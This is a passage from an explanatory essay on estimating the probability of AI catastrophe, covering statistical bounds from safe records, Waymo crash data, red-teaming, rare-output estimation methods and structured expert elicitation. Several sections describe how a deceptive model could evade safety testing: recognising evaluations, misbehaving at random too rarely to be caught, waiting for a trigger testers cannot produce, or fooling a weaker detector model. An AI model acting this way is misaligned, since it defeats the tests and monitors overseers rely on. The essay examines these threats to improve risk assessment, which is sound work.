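Staged deployment is still worth doing, because it exposes dangers that show up early. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of one in ten million per flight, while the other 10% have a risk of one in 100. A passenger on an early flight of a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the chance that the model is one of the bad ones falls to about five in a million, and the total risk per flight falls to about 1.5 in ten million.

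That rapid improvement depends on knowing that a bad model fails often. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) drops that assumption. An assessor might be 80% confident that the accident risk is at most one in 100,000 per use, but unable to say how high it is otherwise. After 1,000 accident-free uses, the worst-case risk is still about one in 10,000. A longer record rules out the frequent faults, but slightly rarer ones then become the worst case.

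### What driverless cars had to count

Road testing also produced a comparison with human drivers, which is better evidence than a clean record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. Together the figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Chance alone could shift a count of 185 by about 15% in either direction, so the gap is far too large to be luck. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes an independent study with a similar result, 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for humans, over about 50 million miles.

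The largest driverless record in the world, at 271 million miles, is strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths, the rarest and worst outcome. At the 2013 American rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the 3/*n* rule requires to support the claim that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers.

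An average can also hide danger in a particular setting. Despite the overall figures, Californian regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off freeways in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. A record should work this way, with small failures exposing a weakness before it causes many large ones.

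AI developers have plenty of small failures to count, but these are less closely linked to catastrophe than minor car accidents are to fatal ones. A scraped bumper and a fatal crash are both collisions, and speed and luck account for much of the difference, whereas a chatbot inventing a legal citation is not a small version of an AI takeover. Even a log of more relevant failures can mislead if it lacks detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. If the log records only that the monitor erred, reliability claims can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. An AI company would have the same problem if it logged its models' honest mistakes and their attempts to deceive staff as the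 same kind of failure.

### When quiet fits both theories

All the calculations so far assume that a dangerous system has some chance of failing during the record. Many people who fear misalignment reject this assumption. They think current models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever their aims, and that the danger will come with later models.

Bayes' rule shows what a quiet record is worth against that view:

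posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio compares how probable each theory made what happened. "AI is safe" and "AI is safe now and will be dangerous later" both predict no catastrophe up to now, so the ratio is close to 1. A person who gave the second theory a 10% chance before the years without a catastrophe should still give it about 10%, and the same reasoning applies to a person who started at 90%.

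The essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value, given the evidence. The risk of an asteroid impact is canonical, even though nobody has watched a large asteroid hit, because each new measurement of an orbit is direct evidence of whether the asteroid will hit Earth. The essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because people start from different frameworks, each of which makes some futures simple to describe and others complicated. A preference for simple theories then gives the same future very different prior probabilities, and the absence of a catastrophe so far does not bring those probabilities closer together.

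More eventful evidence may not settle the disagreement either. Suppose a new model finds many unknown security holes. One camp becomes more worried because it sees AI abilities growing faster than our control over them, while another becomes less worried because it sees a warning that will finally move governments to act. The essay compares the disagreement to a random walk because each new event can widen or narrow it.

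The essay is right that a record without catastrophe shouldn't lower our estimate of a danger that depends on an ability no model has yet had. But it goes too far in claiming that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. Someone who gives a 20% chance to a catastrophe in the next 20 years, equally likely in any of them, should lower that to 11% after ten years without one. Only a theory that specifies no date or level of ability for the catastrophe can remain consistent with a safe record indefinitely. Once models have the feared abilities and real opportunities to use them, the absence of catastrophe becomes evidence of safety, although that evidence is weaker if a system could be waiting for a better opportunity.

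It is also difficult to establish that a record contains no catastrophe. Mass death is hard to miss, but no finite stretch of history can show that a loss of human control is permanent. The essay makes this point about any catastrophe defined by permanence. A slow transfer of decisions to machines could already have become irreversible while the count of catastrophes was still zero.

### Observations that would separate the theories

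The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on an observable event that must come before catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower everyone's estimate. One of its examples is an AI system that acquires $100 million worth of illicit computing resources by itself. Such an event would be hard to ignore, but it would come rather late. Until models can do this, its absence is also weak evidence about the risk.

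An observation would be more useful if it could happen early and if its probability differed greatly between the two theories. Suppose investigators look for a model that secretly works against its developers when it believes nobody is watching. To use invented numbers, they would catch such a model 30% of the time if the "dangerous later" theory is true, and would think they had found one 1% of the time if AI is safe. Finding one gives a likelihood ratio of 30, which raises a 10% belief in later danger to about 77%. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because the search misses most dangerous systems. It gives a ratio of 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71, which lowers the 10% belief only to about 7%.

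If covert misbehaviour became rarer with each more capable generation, in situations the models had no reason to think were tests, that would count against the theory of later danger. A steady increase would support it. How informative either trend is depends on whether models can recognise a test, which is a problem for any method that samples their responses. Real incidents give only partial evidence because they stop short of the final harm. The best evidence would be a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings. Like inspecting the seals on a boiler, this would let people assess the danger without waiting for a failure.

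### Only survivors can read the record

Evidence about extinction has a further problem, which philosophers call observer selection. If the annual risk of extinction had been 50% since 2022, humanity would have had a 1 in 16 chance of surviving four years. If the risk had been negligible, survival would have been almost certain. On an ordinary reading, survival therefore favours the lower risk by a likelihood ratio of about 16 to 1. But anyone able to look at the record in 2026 was bound to find that humanity had survived, whichever risk was correct. If the evidence should be described this way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and four years of survival provide no evidence for either risk over the other.

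Critics of this reasoning often imagine a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 expert marksmen, hears the volley and finds himself unhurt. Although he could not have observed his own death, his survival still needs an explanation, and he should suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

The dispute is about what counts as the evidence. An assessor who weights each theory by how many observers would survive if it were true will penalise the high-risk theory by a factor of 16, which gives the ordinary answer. An assessor who asks only what a typical surviving observer would see finds no difference between the theories. The second approach has some appeal for disasters in the distant past, such as asteroid impacts that could have prevented humans from evolving, because nobody was around beforehand to make a prediction. It is less convincing for AI, because people alive in 2022 could have noted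 that a 50% annual risk would probably kill them by 2026. It is hard to see why the failure of that prediction shouldn't count against the high-risk theory.

Observer selection also applies only where the harm removes the observers, so it doesn't distort the record of smaller disasters or of a loss of control that people survive. It can partly distort the record of near misses, because a world with many narrow escapes is less likely to have survivors who can count them. For AI, the effect matters little in practice. Four years without a catastrophe rule out only annual risks above about 53%, so discarding that evidence would hardly change what anyone can claim about a limit of one in 100 million.

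## Bounds from red teaming and rare-behaviour estimation

Red teaming lets developers search for failures before ordinary use reveals them. When a red team finds a failure, it proves that the failure is possible but not how often it will happen, since the team may have needed an input that no user would ever type. When a red team finds nothing, the result bounds the risk only if the search covered the inputs that matter, and it is usually hard to say what a skilled search has covered.

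A more precise way to read such results comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The centre, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, treats the red team as a random process that produces inputs. Call this process *D*, let *M*(*x*) be the model's response to an input *x*, and let *C* be a detector that gives 1 for a catastrophic response and 0 for any other. The quantity of interest is then

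Pr(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1), with *x* drawn from *D*.

This probability has a definite value even if the team has never succeeded. A team that has failed a thousand times might still have a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding on its next attempt. But the value applies only to *D*. Users may try things the team never thought of, and an attacker may put in far more effort than the team did.

### What random testing can bound

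The simplest choice for *D* is a random sample of the queries users send. Suppose a developer tests 100,000 of them and sees no bad response. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at most 3 responses in 100,000 are bad. At a billion queries a day, that allows up to 30,000 bad responses a day. To bring the bound down to one a day, the developer would have to test three billion queries, judge every response, and find none bad.

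The usual way of testing can also make a model look safer than it is. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

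Whether an answer is harmful therefore depends on both which query happens to arrive and how the model happens to answer it. If *q*(*x*) is the probability of a harmful answer to query *x*, the overall rate is the average of *q*(*x*) over all queries, and a few queries with a high *q*(*x*) can account for most of it. If one query in a million has a *q* of one half and the rest are safe, the overall rate is one in two million, or 500 harmful answers a day. A test of 100,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones.

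To get below the sampling limit, researchers have to learn more from each test than whether the response was bad.

### Forecasting the worst query

A query that has never produced a harmful answer still has some probability *q* of producing one, and it matters whether *q* is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure *q* for each query in a small test and forecast the highest *q* in a much larger set. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

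The procedure is short. Each query gets a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *q*), which rises as *q* rises. For many kinds of distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line once the scores are high enough:

ln Pr(score > ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. On this line, −ln *q* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

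Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries has a *q* of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a *q* of one in 10,000. Then −ln *q* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with every further factor of ten, *q* will be about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000, and 1 in 15 for the worst of a million. A developer who had seen no harmful answers would still have good reason to expect some query to produce them regularly.

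For the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A simpler method, which fits one curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which gives false reassurance, 72% of the time, against 34% for the extreme-value method.

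These forecasts mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence, such as a particular instruction for making chlorine gas. Researchers can calculate that probability with little compute, but a model could give the same instruction in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted every answer that contained a keyword such as "bleach". This count comes closer to measuring how often a model gives useful instructions, though it would also include warnings never to mix bleach with vinegar.

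Jones and colleagues also tested the method on misaligned choices. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives to an AI assistant, and then asked the assistant multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, it was off by 0.14. These questions are more relevant to misalignment than the chlorine gas example, but multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools, and Jones and colleagues give a similar warning.

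None of the forecasts went beyond three orders of magnitude. The researchers say that reaching billions of queries takes "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice the longest extrapolation they tested. The straight line is also reliable only if the most dangerous queries are extreme versions of the ones in the test. A model might, for example, misbehave only when it sees evidence that its developers have lost access to their own servers. Its scores on all other queries could be unremarkable, and a line fitted to them would not reveal the exception.

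### Making the rare answer common

Measuring *q* by brute force is expensive, because an answer with a probability of one in a million takes about a million samples to appear once. Importance sampling avoids the wait by sampling from an altered model that gives the bad answer far more often, and then correcting for the alteration. If the original model gives a certain answer once in a million times and the altered one gives it once in ten, each appearance counts as only 1/100,000 of an appearance. A thousand samples from the altered model would contain about 100 such answers, and

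100 × (1/100,000) ÷ 1,000 = one in a million,

which is the right figure, at a thousandth of the cost of waiting for a single natural example.

In general, let *p*(*y*) be the probability of answer *y* under the original model and *r*(*y*) its probability under the altered one. Let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. After *k* samples from the altered model, the estimate is

(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*y*) × *p*(*y*)/*r*(*y*).

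To build the altered model, Angell and colleagues record the original model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) on safe and unsafe examples. They subtract the safe average from the unsafe average and add the difference to the activations as the model generates text, which pushes it towards unsafe answers. If the push is too strong, the altered model produces harmful answers that the original would almost never give, and these contribute almost nothing to the estimate. So they also blend the two models, or switch to the original after the first few words, and search for the settings that give the steadiest estimates.

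The results agreed with brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. But the brute-force check used only 10,000 samples per request, so it could not confirm estimates much below one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far lower, such as five in a trillion for the probability that the model Phi-4 gives a harmful answer when asked how to make a person feel inferior because of their gender.

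Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each request. The worst rewording of the request about gender raised Phi-4's estimated probability by a factor of 300 million, to 1.5 in 1,000. Qwen2.5-7B's estimate was exactly zero for the original wording and 14% for one rewording. Choosing the worst of 25 exaggerates the usual effect, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common. A tiny estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence even about the same request worded differently.

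The researchers next used the estimates to predict the worst case among queries they had held back. If *F*(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)^*n*.

An estimate of *F* from a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests predicted the results for the other 70% well. But each request had 25 versions, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can handle new wordings, but weaker evidence that it can handle new subjects.

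### Down to one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply importance sampling to much rarer events. They retrain the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Most of their events are simple, such as a particular token (a word or fragment of a word) appearing somewhere in the output. They chose these because they could calculate the true probability from the model's next-token probabilities, without waiting for the token to appear. This gives them an independent check, which the estimate of five in a trillion for Phi-4 lacks.

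For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the retraining. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, 95% of the estimates fell within about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the truth, averaged over the events. The FAA tolerates a factor of three, so an AI developer using this method would have to aim well below the limit to allow for error.

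A more serious problem is that the altered model may find only some of the routes to a bad event. Suppose a model can cause harm by one route with probability one in a billion and by another with probability one in a million. Retraining might produce an altered model that takes the first route half the time and hardly ever takes the second. A thousand samples would then give a steady estimate near one in a billion, which is a thousand times too low. The method is still right on average in theory, because the second route would appear in some extremely rare run and receive an enormous weight, but nobody would see that run in practice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual diagnostics can look normal while a whole route is missing.

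The method also needs a measurable signal that tends to rise as the event gets closer. If the event is an agent deleting a database it should not touch, the signal could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command, but there is no obvious signal for a plan that nobody has imagined.

### Searching inputs, or looking inside

The methods for a single query don't estimate how often dangerous queries arrive. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the standard experiment for this part of the problem, which they call low-probability estimation. They used three very small models and always chose the most probable next token, so that the answers involved no randomness. They then fed the models random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled Spanish words, and asked how often a model would output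 a given token.

To learn the true frequencies, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They kept tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always have missed the token.

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling on the inputs. Both repeatedly change tokens to raise the target's score, and weight each success by how likely that input was to arise naturally. This resembles red teaming, and Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can produce a probability in this way if the weights can be calculated. Calculating them would be very hard for the adaptive, partly human red teaming that companies do before a release, because nobody knows the probability that an expert tester would have thought of a particular trick.

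The other two methods don't need to find an input that makes the model output the target token. The better of them, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's internal state just before the output for each input. It splits each state into a part that pushes towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target token. The calculation is valid only if the two parts are independent, an assumption that also causes problems in fault trees for aircraft.

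Wu and Hilton found that searching the inputs worked best, followed by decomposition. The last method, which fits a bell curve to the target's score, was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. But their scoring formula breaks down when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's outputs using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer who needed the estimate would not have.

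*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) repeated the comparison with a formula that can score an estimate of zero, so it didn't need the adjustment. The input searches now looked much worse. For the rarest tokens, they often found no successful input and so gave an estimate of zero. Decomposition avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

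Parulekar and Liu also added their own method, which breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance give an overall probability of one in a billion. At each step, the algorithm keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the target, copies them, and moves the copies to explore nearby states. Its estimates were the least biased but varied more than those from decomposition.

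The best method depends on how heavily the scoring penalises underestimates. If it penalises errors in both directions about equally, the new method beats all the others on two of the three models and ties with decomposition on the third. If underestimates are penalised much more heavily, decomposition does best because it tends to overestimate. Someone making a numerical tolerance claim should prefer overestimates to underestimates. However, a method that usually overestimates across a few hundred tokens may still underestimate the probability of the one behaviour that matters.

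Even the reference values are imprecise for events this rare. An event with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the frequency used as the true value has a standard error of about 48%. A search over internal states may also include some that do not correspond to any text a user could enter. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic, "not a formal safety-certification method", and have tried it only on models with one to four layers.

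### From a bad output to a catastrophe

All these figures are rates of a detectable output on a known distribution of inputs. A claim that the probability of catastrophic misalignment is within a set tolerance needs a detector that recognises catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker model that developers already trust as the detector. The weaker model could have more time than the stronger one, query it about each part of its plan, run experiments, and flag whatever it doesn't understand.

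If such a detector caught a steady 10% of catastrophic actions, the measured rate would be a tenth of the true rate, and an assessor who knew the 10% could correct for it. But no one has enough real catastrophes to measure that share. The centre's *Competing with sampling* adds that a model smarter than the detector could work out how to fool it. The detector could then catch none of the catastrophic actions that a deceptive model would choose.

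False alarms push the estimate up. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless response in a billion can't support an estimate below one in a billion, however good the sampling method is. Russell's limit, spread over a year's queries, is tens of billions of times stricter than that, and no known way of judging text is nearly that precise.

Some catastrophes may also involve no single harmful output to detect. If people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems, each response could be harmless, and even helpful, on its own.

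#### When use differs from the test

A detector is only useful on the inputs it sees, and deployment brings new ones. There is a simple rule for how much this can matter. If no dangerous input is more than *r* times as common in real use as in the test, then

rate in use ≤ *r* × rate in the test.

With a test rate of one in a billion and an *r* of 1,000, the rate in use could be as high as one in a million. The results with reworded requests show that a small change in the inputs could easily produce a shift that large. If the test could never have produced a particular dangerous input, *r* is infinite and the test gives no bound.

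One remedy is to broaden the test distribution. At the extreme, a tester could use completely random text, which includes every possible input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, any particular 20-token message would have a probability of about one in 10⁹⁴, so *r* would be astronomically large. The Alignment Research Center also suggests having other AI systems write realistic dangerous inputs. This is more promising, but those systems may also miss some.

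Testers can learn a good deal about ordinary use from past queries. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argues that sampling these queries is safe because nobody has optimised the mix of homework questions and requests for relationship advice to deceive a safety team. This is reasonable for most users, but less so for attackers, who adapt to each new model, or for businesses that give a model new tools as soon as it can handle them.

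#### Long tasks

Nearly all the experiments examine single, short answers, but an agent that works for hours may take thousands of actions. If each of 10,000 actions has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster, the chance of disaster over the whole task is about 1%.

Importance sampling also becomes less stable as the output gets longer, because each sample's weight is the product of the probability ratios at every token. If the altered model's probabilities differ from the original's by 1% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight after 10,000 tokens differs from 1 by a factor of about 10⁴³. A single sample with a very large weight can outweigh all the others. Yang and colleagues tested outputs of up to 50 tokens.

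Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to conversations by adding a second model to play the user. For an agent, the simulation would also have to include websites, coworkers and other software, and any errors in it would carry over into the estimate. Catastrophic plans may depend on details that the simulation leaves out, such as which employee can approve a large payment without a second signature.

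#### When the model knows it is a test

All the methods assume that a model treats a test input as it would treat the same input in real use. That assumption is no longer safe, because in 2026 developers reported in their system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) that some models show signs of recognising evaluations. This doesn't prove that the models have hidden aims, since a well-behaved model could notice that a scenario looks artificial and act no differently.

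The possible error is easy to calculate. Let *t* be the chance that a deceptive model mistakes a test for real use, and *h* the chance that it does serious harm on an occasion it believes to be real. Then

rate in tests = *t* × *h*, while rate in use ≈ *h*.

If *t* is one in a million and *h* is one in 10,000, the rate in tests is one in ten billion. Even a perfect estimate of that rate would be a million times too low for real use. Tests made from real past queries are harder to recognise, which raises *t*. But few past queries give a model the chance to cause a catastrophe, and building a fake chance that convinces a capable model takes a lot of work.

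A deceptive model might not need to recognise tests to evade them. The Alignment Research Center notes that it could misbehave at random, so rarely that testing would miss it. At a billion queries a day, a model that misbehaved once in ten billion queries would do so about 36 times a year, but a test of 100,000 queries would have a one in 100,000 chance of catching it.

### Catching a deceptive model by its mistakes

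In response to the problem of recognition, the Alignment Research Center argues that a deceptive model will probably make some mistakes about whether it is being tested, so *t* is small but not zero. A red team might never find an input that causes such a mistake, but an estimator that works from the model's internals might still detect that such inputs exist.

The estimate would not have to be accurate. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model would almost never stumble into one by accident. The centre gives an example in which a detector flags an action only if 20 features are extreme at the same time. If each is extreme one time in 100 and they are independent, the probability is

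(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

A deceptive model with a harmful-behaviour rate of one in ten billion on the test is 10³⁰ times worse than a model with a rate of 10⁻⁴⁰. An estimator could be wrong by a factor of a million in either direction and still tell the two apart. This is a strong argument, and it requires much less than a numerical tolerance claim, because the estimate only has to show that a model would sometimes choose to do harm.

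The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the estimator can find the link between the features. A deliberate plan is a common cause, like the contaminated hydraulic fluid in an aircraft. An estimator that missed the plan and treated the 20 features as independent would give 10⁻⁴⁰ for the deceptive model as well. The centre gives a simple example of this error. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes the same function again, and checks whether the answers match. The answers always match, but a method that models the network one layer at a time misses the connection, treats the two answers as separate coin flips, and estimates that they match half the time.

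A model could also wait for a signal that testers cannot produce. The centre's example is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts someone will solve one day. No red team could write that input, and the model would be unlikely to mistake another input for it. The centre hopes that an estimator could eventually use the model's own information about future inputs, but has no method for this yet.

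One can, at least in principle, estimate the probability of a behaviour without finding an example of it. Wu and Hilton consider a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a code designed so that nobody can work out the input from it. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but anyone can estimate that code's probability by treating the codes as random. Trained networks are harder to estimate this way because training gives them non-random structure, and a dangerous aim would be part of that structure.

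So far the experiments have gone better on random networks than on trained ones. The centre reported early on that its internal methods had not beaten importance sampling, and Wu and Hilton found the same. In 2026 it reported a clearer success in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. The researchers calculated the average output of these MLPs (a simple type of neural network) directly from their weights, without running them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the calculation sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Using as much computing as *N* sample runs, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N*, where sampling is almost useless, with an error below 30%.

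These networks had random weights and received random noise as input, so they had no learned behaviour or hidden aims. The method starts from bell-curve approximations and tracks small departures from them, but training can create large and specific departures. The centre therefore plans to record each new piece of structure as it forms during training and pass that information to the estimator. The centre thinks inspecting the finished weights may not be enough, because cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

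That plan is still mostly an outline. The Alignment Research Center says its researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and use it. It would consider good examples in simple settings a huge win, and continued failure to find them "a huge red flag".

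## Structured expert elicitation and forecasts

When neither an operating record nor a test can supply a probability, assessors can ask experts. Structured expert elicitation follows a fixed procedure for choosing the experts, questioning them and combining their answers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI, along with a check on the experts' calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. AI catastrophe has no observed frequency, so the check has to use other questions.

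### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer privately, an organiser circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts revise. After two or more rounds, the organiser usually reports the median. Anonymity keeps a famous professor from dominating the group, but experts can still see from the summaries when their answers are far from everyone else's. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which social influence made people's estimates converge without making them more accurate.

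In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a probability that the truth lies between the extremes. The experts then compare answers in an open discussion, mainly to find out whether they understood the question the same way and know the same evidence. They answer again in private, and the organiser averages the second set of answers.

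SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, ends with one probability distribution that the whole group accepts. A facilitator asks the experts to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion, even if their own beliefs still differ. The result is easy to use, but it depends on a skilled facilitator and can hide how much the experts disagreed at the start.

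The rule for combining answers matters most when probabilities are small. If one engineer says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, their ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, roughly what it would be if the second engineer had said zero. Their geometric mean is 1 in 10,000. Neither rule is correct in general, and in this case the choice between them changes the estimate by a factor of five.

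### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers. For each of these *seed questions*, an expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates, which divide the range of possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth falls into these bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

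Let *p*ᵢ be these expected shares and *s*ᵢ the shares observed over *N* seed questions. The mismatch is

*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

For a well-calibrated expert, 2*N* × *I* roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that luck alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke added an information score, which rises as the ranges narrow. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff.

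In a hypothetical example, three experts each answer 20 seed questions about valves. If an expert is well calibrated, one true value would fall in the lowest band, nine in each of the two middle bands and one in the highest.

| Expert | True values in each band | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 75% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 25% |
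| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0% |

Now the analyst asks how likely a new type of valve is to fail in its first year. A says 30%, B says 10% and C says 1%. Equal weights give about 14%, and performance weights give 25%. In a full study the analyst would average whole distributions in the same way. Half of the true values fell outside C's ranges, which should have contained 90% of them, though the narrowness of those ranges probably made C sound the best informed. Calibration scores vary by factors of thousands and information scores usually by a factor of a few, so narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration.

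Testing experts on questions with known answers works for valves because an analyst can find 20 such questions about valves. For AI catastrophe, an analyst could use questions about benchmark scores or security incidents, but experts who answer those well may not be much better at judging what goals a far more capable system would have.

The method also can't test very small probabilities. If an expert says "1 in 1,000" about events that really happen 1 time in 100, it takes about 300 such questions to expose the error, by the 3/*n* rule. If the expert says "1 in 100 million" and the truth is 1 in 10 million, it takes about 30 million questions.

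### What nuclear regulators could check

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used expert panels in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five power plants. It had failure data for pumps and diesel generators, but not for questions such as whether molten fuel, blown out of a reactor vessel under pressure, would burst the containment building. Reviewers had criticised the 1987 draft for using expert judgement loosely. For the final version, the regulator trained its experts in stating probabilities, gave them time to study the evidence and do their own calculations, had them discuss the issues, and then interviewed them individually. It weighted their judgements equally and published their reasoning.

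These experts judged particular links in a chain of events, mostly physical quantities such as pressures and temperatures, so engineers could check some of the judgements. They pressurized scale models of containment buildings until the models failed. In the 1990s, their experiments on ejected fuel led the regulator to treat it as a smaller threat to most large containments than many had feared.

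The regulator had more trouble with earthquakes. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the electricity industry's research institute each elicited estimates of earthquake hazard at plants in the eastern United States, and their average estimates differed greatly. One of Livermore's five experts on ground motion accounted for much of the gap. A committee set up to resolve the conflict concluded in 1997 that many of the pitfalls in such studies were procedural. For the most important studies, it recommended workshops where experts challenge one another's evidence and try to represent the full range of defensible views, including views they don't hold.

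Geologists can test such estimates independently. Small earthquakes are common enough to count. In some deserts, boulders have stood balanced on narrow bases for thousands of years, so shaking strong enough to topple them can't have occurred there in that time.

The planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada needed estimates for ground motions with an annual probability of one in 100 million, the same as Stuart Russell's limit for human extinction. When analysts extended the experts' distributions that far, they got shaking stronger than any ever recorded, and probably stronger than the local rock could transmit. The experts had given sensible answers about ordinary uncertainty, but no data constrained the tails of their distributions, which produced the absurd result. Analysts could tell it was absurd from what they knew about the rock, but there is no comparable physical limit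 for checking a one-in-100-million estimate about AI.

### The tournament and the survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting geopolitical questions, and 80 experts on particular risks. They forecast first alone and then in teams, with rewards for persuasive arguments.

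A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the AI experts gave 12% and the superforecasters about 2%. For extinction caused by AI, the AI experts gave 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%.

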